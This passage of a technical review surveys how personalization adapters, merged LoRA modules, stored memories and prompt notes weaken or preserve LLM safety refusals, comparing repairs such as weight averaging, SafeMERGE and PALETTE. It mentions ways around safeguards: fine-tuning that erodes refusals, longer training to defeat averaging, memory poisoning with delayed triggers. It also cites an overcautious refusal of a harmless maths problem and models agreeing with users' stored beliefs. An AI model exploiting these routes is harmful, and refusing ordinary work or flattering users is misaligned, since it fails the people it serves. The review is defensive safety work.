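These results are weak evidence about ordinary preferences, because the researchers mixed in harmful examples after finding that harmless data didn't consistently damage safety. They tested with fixed prompts and counted refusals by matching phrases. They also didn't compare their method with running the whole adapter at a lower strength, so it's hard to tell how much the choice of directions contributed.

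### Averaging with the original model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested that simpler option in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They took a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, with a share $\lambda$ for the fine-tuned weights. For a LoRA adapter, this is the same as scaling its weight update by $\lambda$. The method needs no safety data, base model or estimate of safety directions.

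They trained adapters for four harmless tasks on three models, with three random seeds each. The table gives harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose original rate was 1.2 percent:

| Task | Harmful responses, full strength | Harmful responses, averaged | Task score, full strength | Task score, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Replies to patients | 38.9% | 4.1% | 57.1 | 57.4 |
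| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Calling software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 89.9 | 92.7 |

The task scores all rose slightly, so these tasks did not need full strength. The repair was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B, where it lowered the rate from 17.9 percent after reasoning training to 12.3 percent, still above the original 9.1 percent.

Of these tasks, replying to patients is probably the most similar to a preference module. The training data were real doctors' answers, and the score measures how closely the model's replies resemble them. This adapter damaged Llama's refusals the most, and averaging removed nearly all of that damage.

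However, that success was partly luck, because Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by the task score alone. When they averaged along an arc instead of a straight line and chose $\lambda$ the same way, the medical score was slightly higher (57.9), but the harmful-response rate was 24.3 percent. The arc between two nearly identical sets of weights is almost straight, so the difference probably came from a higher $\lambda$.

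Farn and colleagues did not run jailbreak tests or try harmful training data. Relying on averaging to stop a malicious user would be risky, because the user could train longer to make up for the lower strength.

### Merging only some layers

Averaging weakens the user's adapter everywhere, including in layers where it does no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to avoid this by changing only the layers that look unsafe. First they train a second adapter, $\Delta W_s$, on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe responses, and reuse it for every task. They then apply Safe LoRA's cosine test to each layer of the user's adapter, $\Delta W_f$. Where the cosine falls below the threshold, they mix the two:

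$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s.$$

The other layers keep the user's adapter at full strength. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the method changed 28 to 34 of the adapted layers.

The next table compares it with other repairs after training on harmless maths problems. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate on DirectHarm, a static test, followed by maths accuracy. "Averaging" is Farn and colleagues' method.

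| Model | Original | Ordinary adapter | Averaging | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 19.4 / 78.1 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

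SafeMERGE was the safest method on all four models and barely reduced maths performance. The results were similar for medical questions. But on three of the four models it was safer than the original, so it must have added safety as well as preserving it. The added safety presumably came from the safety adapter, which averaging and Safe LoRA don't have.

A fairer comparison for SafeMERGE is mixing safety examples into the user's training data. On the same maths test, mixing gave harmful-response rates of 7.5, 12.5, 13.7 and 12.5 percent, at most 5.5 points higher than SafeMERGE's. Mixing may be nearly as good and much simpler for a service that trains the adapters itself, but SafeMERGE also works on finished adapters.

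It is doubtful that the cosine test finds the unsafe layers. The test ignores sign, so it can't catch updates opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues write that it catches both opposed and perpendicular ones. They defend the test by comparing it with choosing layers by distance, which cut Llama-3.1's maths accuracy to 42.1 percent. The original model scored 73.8 percent, so that merge probably damaged the model in general.

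A better control would mix the safety adapter into the same number of layers chosen at random. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar control for SaRFT with randomly chosen examples, and most of the safety gain remained.

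## Designing preference modules that combine predictably

A weight repair has to work with what an adapter has already learned, but a developer who controls the training can decide beforehand which requests a module may affect, which preferences it may carry, and whether to train a preference into the weights at all. Most of the modules in these experiments carry safety rules, so applying the designs to preferences about tone and length takes some extrapolation. No design provides every kind of predictability: that separate tests predict the combined result, that effects add, that order doesn't matter, and that problems can be detected early with little compute.

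### Adapters that stay inactive outside their subject

Two adapters interfere when one of them responds to requests meant for the other. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters to avoid this. The adapters are for professionals, such as vaccine researchers, who legitimately need to discuss a subject that the model normally refuses to discuss. Each adapter covers one subject, and the provider adds several together for someone whose work spans more than one.

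Each adapter also learns to leave all other subjects alone. It sits in a single block (layer) of the model. For a request $x$ outside its subject, let $h(x)$ be the activations that the original block passes on, and $h_\theta(x)$ the activations that it passes on with the adapter attached. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|h_\theta(x) - h(x)\|^2$$

over harmless requests and over harmful requests on other subjects. Borderline examples matter most here, so Tan, Song and colleagues first do a short trial run and look for the off-subject requests whose refusals it weakened most. They then include those requests in the real training. When they skipped this step for a hate-speech adapter, refusals on disinformation fell from 98.9 to 63.2 percent. With the step, they fell only to 85.7 percent.

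Their interference analysis concerns one weight matrix $W_0$ with a fixed input $h$. Adapter $i$ changes the matrix by $\Delta W_i$, so it disturbs the output by $\epsilon_i(h) = \|\Delta W_i h\|$. For a request on adapter $k$'s subject, the merged matrix differs from the matrix with adapter $k$ alone by

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i\neq k}\Delta W_i h\Bigr\| \;\le\; \sum_{i\neq k}\epsilon_i(h).$$

If two other adapters disturb the output by 0.1 and 0.2, together they can disturb it by at most 0.3, regardless of the angles between them. An engineer could also measure each adapter's disturbance once on a set of harmful requests. For 1,000 modules, that takes 1,000 measurements instead of almost half a million tests of pairs.

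However, a bound on one matrix does not limit the refusal rate, and Tan, Song and colleagues say that only experiments can show how the whole model behaves. The assumption that the input is fixed can also fail. In their pictures of the activations, the disinformation adapter acts at layer 13 and the hate-speech adapter at layer 14, so the hate-speech adapter may receive activations that the disinformation adapter has already changed.

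The results for single adapters let us check whether the effects add. The table gives the average refusal rate on the three harmful subjects that neither adapter in a pair was meant to affect. The forecast adds the two adapters' separate effects.

| Pair of adapters | Llama-2-7B: forecast | Observed | Llama-3.1-8B: forecast | Observed | Qwen2.5-14B: forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
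| Violence, hate | 85.0% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Hate, disinformation | 94.7% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 95.3% |
| Disinformation, sexual content | 93.5% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 70.9% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Sexual content, illegal acts | 87.4% | 86.2% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Illegal acts, violence | 93.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 83.4% | 89.8% | 93.1% |

On the two newer models, eight of the ten adapter pairs had slightly higher refusal rates than forecast. Two adapters probably weaken refusals on some of the same borderline requests, so adding their separate effects counts those requests twice. But three of the fifteen combinations had refusal rates 11 to 15 points below the forecast. On Llama-3.1, the disinformation adapter and the sexual-content adapter each left the refusal rate for violent requests at 95.2 percent. Together, they were forecast to leave it at 90.4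 percent, but the observed rate was 73.5 percent. A developer who tested the adapters only separately would have predicted most pairs correctly but missed this drop.

The constraint still does much better than making the selection at run time. With the hate and disinformation adapters merged, Llama-3.1 refused 95.2 percent of violent requests, compared with 48.2 percent under an older method that decides during each request whether to steer the model. Across all the pairs in the table, merging lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 2.2 points and maths scores by at most 3.9. These tests identified refusals by key phrases, used no adaptive attacks on the merged models, and combined only two adapters at a time. The published figures for a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeat two of the Llama-3.1 rows exactly, presumably because of a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence.

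A tone module has to be active on most requests, because a user who prefers blunt answers wants them nearly everywhere. Its developer could still train it to reproduce the original activations on harmful requests. The user would then get refusals in the usual apologetic style, which seems a minor drawback. Two tone modules could still interfere with each other on ordinary questions, but the likely result is an overly curt answer.

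The main difficulty is collecting the right examples. Leaving one unrelated subject out of the training mostly did no harm, but leaving out a closely related one reduced refusals. Leaving out harmful requests written in the user's own chatty style might have a similar effect, since they would resemble the ordinary messages the module is supposed to act on.

### One adapter for the whole list

Instead of adding adapters together, the provider can generate a single one for everything a user needs. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) does this for subsets of safety policies, using a hypernetwork like those that write adapters from user profiles. A frozen model turns the text of each policy into a list of numbers. Attention layers combine the lists for the policies that are switched on and ignore the others. A small network then converts the result into one LoRA adapter, which every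 layer of the model shares.

The training data came from a reasoning model that answered harmful prompts with and without the relevant policy in view. The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that gave the matching answer without the policy text. With every policy on, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the original model and 93.6 percent with the policies written into the prompt. Requests averaged 577 tokens, down from 2,082 with the policies in the prompt. Training a separate model for every subset of policies would be impractical, since eight policies have 256 subsets.

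Switching a policy off did not always have the expected effect. When Pathmanathan and Huang turned off the policy on sexual content, the model reasoned about that policy less, but its answers stayed safe. They saw similar results with violence. They attribute this to the original model having already learned to refuse such requests, with or without explicit reasoning. This is reassuring about safety, but it also means the list of active policies doesn't fully determine what the model does. A preference for blunt answers might similarly have little effect where the shared model's habits are strong.

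They also switched off pairs of policies that had never been off together in a training example. Turning off misinformation and privacy cut the 7B model's reasoning about them by 77 and 52 percent, while reasoning about sexual content, whose policy stayed on, changed by only 3 percent. Turning off privacy and sexual content cut reasoning about them by 54 and 31 percent, but reasoning about misinformation also shifted by 34 percent, apparently upward, even though its policy stayed on. So interactions can still occur with a single adapter, but they arise inside the hypernetwork.

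This design removes the problems of cross terms and stacking order, and it lets a developer test the exact adapter that a user will get. It doesn't make effects additive, and the number of combinations stays the same, so the developer can still test only a sample. If one hypernetwork handled both tastes and safety policies, the service would also have to keep the safety policies permanently on, because an error in the list could otherwise switch off a safeguard.

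### Keeping preferences in the prompt or memory

The blunt user's wishes could also stay in a settings box or in the assistant's memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to the prompt. The safety-trained weights then stay as the developer tested them, although the prompt can still change how the model behaves. Deleting the notes restores the original behavior.

*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) added one line to the prompt stating who the user was, and tested 31 identities, such as a religion, an age group or a political affiliation. Naming any identity made GPT-3.5 safer but worse at exam questions, while GPT-4o got better at them. Telling a model that the user was a minor typically made it safer, and telling it that the user was non-binary tended to make it less safe. In one case,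 a model told that the user was Muslim refused a maths problem about renovating and reselling a house, on the grounds that this was illegal.

They summarize the variation as

$$PB = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_u\,\|f(u)-\mu\|^2},$$

where $f(u)$ holds the safety and usefulness scores for identity $u$, and $\mu$ is the average over all identities. If one identity scored 90 and 60 and another 94 and 63, each would lie 2.5 from the average, so $PB$ would be 2.5. The open models they tested scored between 1.63 and 4.76. Adding an instruction to ignore identity lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 3.53 to as little as 1.84, but such instructions often made the model less useful.

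Vijjini and colleagues also combined identities, such as "a middle-aged Hindu man". For three of the four combinations they tried on GPT-3.5, the safety score was close to the average of the scores for the separate parts. If one detail raises safety by 2 points and another by 4, averaging predicts a rise of 3, whereas addition predicts a rise of 6. Information in a prompt may therefore combine predictably by a rule other than addition, but four cases on one old model are weak evidence, and they involved identities rather than preferences about tone.

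Stored memories are closer to what assistants now use. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues gave five models harmless memories of users' routines, hobbies, work and plans, retrieving three for each request. They compared five memory systems with the same assistant without memories. GPT-4o's harmful-response rate rose from 14.5 percent to between 24.5 and 29.3 percent, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9.0 percent to between 21.4 and 30.9 percent. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest increase, from 23.1 to 26.8 percent.

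They attribute this to "intent legitimation", in which the memories make a harmful request seem to have an innocent purpose. In their example, the assistant recalls that the user likes hiking and treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. When they added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, harmful responses rose mainly on requests related to that theme. The system that stored the most abstract notes did the least damage on four of the five models. A note that says only "prefers short answers" might therefore be fairly safe, since it doesn't make any particular harmful request look innocent, but the experiment didn't test such notes separately.

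A memory from one part of a user's life can also improperly affect an answer about another. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in 56.2 percent of test cases on average when all the memories were in one plain list. Grouping the memories under headings such as health, work and family, and letting the software create new headings when needed, lowered the rate by 8.8 percentage points.

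Retrieving only the memories most similar to the request lowered it much further, to 24.4 percent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3 to 71.3 percent. Grouping also did little to reduce the tendency to agree with users' stored beliefs. On a test designed to provoke such agreement, the rate was 96.5 percent with the plain list and around 95 percent with headings. The blunt user could expect some benefit from putting her crime-writing habits and her work email under different headings, but far from complete separation.

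Yet a service that ignored personal information would fail some users. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Models answered such questions with and without a profile of up to ten details about the user, including age, emotional state and history of self-harm. With the profile, the average safety rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

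Some of that gain is built into the scoring, because one of the three rated qualities is how well an answer fits the user's circumstances. This is less of a problem for the other two, sensitivity to risk and empathy. The result is compatible with the harm from memories in Guo, Guo and colleagues' tests, because these scenarios call for careful advice rather than refusal, and the same knowledge of a user can make advice safer while also weakening refusals.

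Wu and colleagues also propose a system, RAISE, that gathers less personal information. It works out in advance which details are most worth asking about for different kinds of query. During a conversation it asks for them in that order, and a second component determines when it has enough information to answer. RAISE asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety ratings by up to 31.6 percent. A preference for short, direct answers would conflict with this approach, since the user might find even two questions tiresome.

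Putting preference notes in the prompt, then, makes them reversible, but tests of separate notes don't reliably predict their combined effect. Each note also makes the prompt longer and the reply slower. Attackers can exploit memory too. Luo and colleagues describe attacks that plant false records through apparently ordinary conversations, and these records can have no effect until a related question comes up much later.

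### Limiting which preferences count

A service can also refuse to personalize certain things, wherever it stores the preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for such limits under the name "bounded personalization". The proposal sorts behaviours into three groups:

- Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise are open to personalization, because they mainly affect the user.
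- Value-laden or sensitive topics, and conversations with vulnerable people, need safeguards such as transparency and user control.
- Facts, safety-critical information and harm to other people stay the same for everyone, whatever the user prefers.

The principle is reasonable, and it would reduce the number of combinations a developer has to test. But it classifies preferences by what they are about, and a module can affect things that its training data never mentions. Warmth belongs in the first group, yet training for warmth raised models' error rates by 7.4 points. JSON output concerns only format, yet steering toward it weakened refusals. A service that accepted both modules because their subjects were harmless would have broken the rules about facts and harm.

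A preference for short answers can also remove safety-critical information. "Yeah, if it thawed in the fridge" is a good short answer about refreezing chicken, but a module that shortened it to "yeah" would remove the condition that protects the user. The limits would work better as tests of the finished module than as a list of permitted preferences. The module's answers may change in tone and length, but their factual accuracy, essential warnings and refusals must stay within a set margin of the shared model's. Testing every module takes more work than checking preferences against a list, and two modules that each pass may still fail when combined.

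### A check outside the adapted model

A separate safety check can limit the damage when a combination goes wrong. A check on the user's request runs before the personalized model does, so no preference module can affect it. A check on the answer can catch harm that wasn't obvious from the request, but it has to work on text in whatever style the module produces.

In the earlier invented two-by-two test, the harmful-response rates were 2 percent for the base model, 4 and 5 percent with one module, and 15 percent with both. If the check stops 90 percent of each model's harmful responses, the rates fall to 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The interaction shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.8, but the combined model still gives harmful responses 7.5 times as often as the base model.

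If an unfamiliar style causes the check to stop only 70 percent of the combined model's harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers that get through is 4.5 percent, higher than the base model's rate without a check. Developers therefore need to test the check on answers from personalized models. They also have to pay to run a second model, which wrongly blocks some harmless answers.

Palette's developers likewise warn against relying on their adapters alone. They propose keeping adapters on the provider's servers and loading them only after checking the user's identity and role. They also propose logging, monitoring and repeated attacks by testers. Each adapter would have a record of its intended scope and known limits, so that the provider could remove or replace it without changing the shared model. A consumer service probably wouldn't need identity checks for a tone module, but the records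 would help it trace a fault to one component.

Some guards also use personal information. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes one that needs no change to the underlying model. One component builds a profile from the user's request and past conversations. Another gives the request a risk score from 0 to 100, decides whether to allow or refuse it, and writes safety criteria for that user. Further checks enforce these criteria as the system works. Such a guard could provide the extra care that Wu and colleagues found some users need.

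It also brings back the problem with memories, because a profile that makes a request look innocent could loosen the criteria. A simple remedy would be to keep common limits that the profile can only tighten. If the common rule blocks requests with a risk score above 60, a history of self-harm could lower that limit to 30 on some subjects, but no hobby, profession or taste for blunt answers could raise it. Professionals who need an exception would have to get it through an authorization separate from their preferences, as in Palette.
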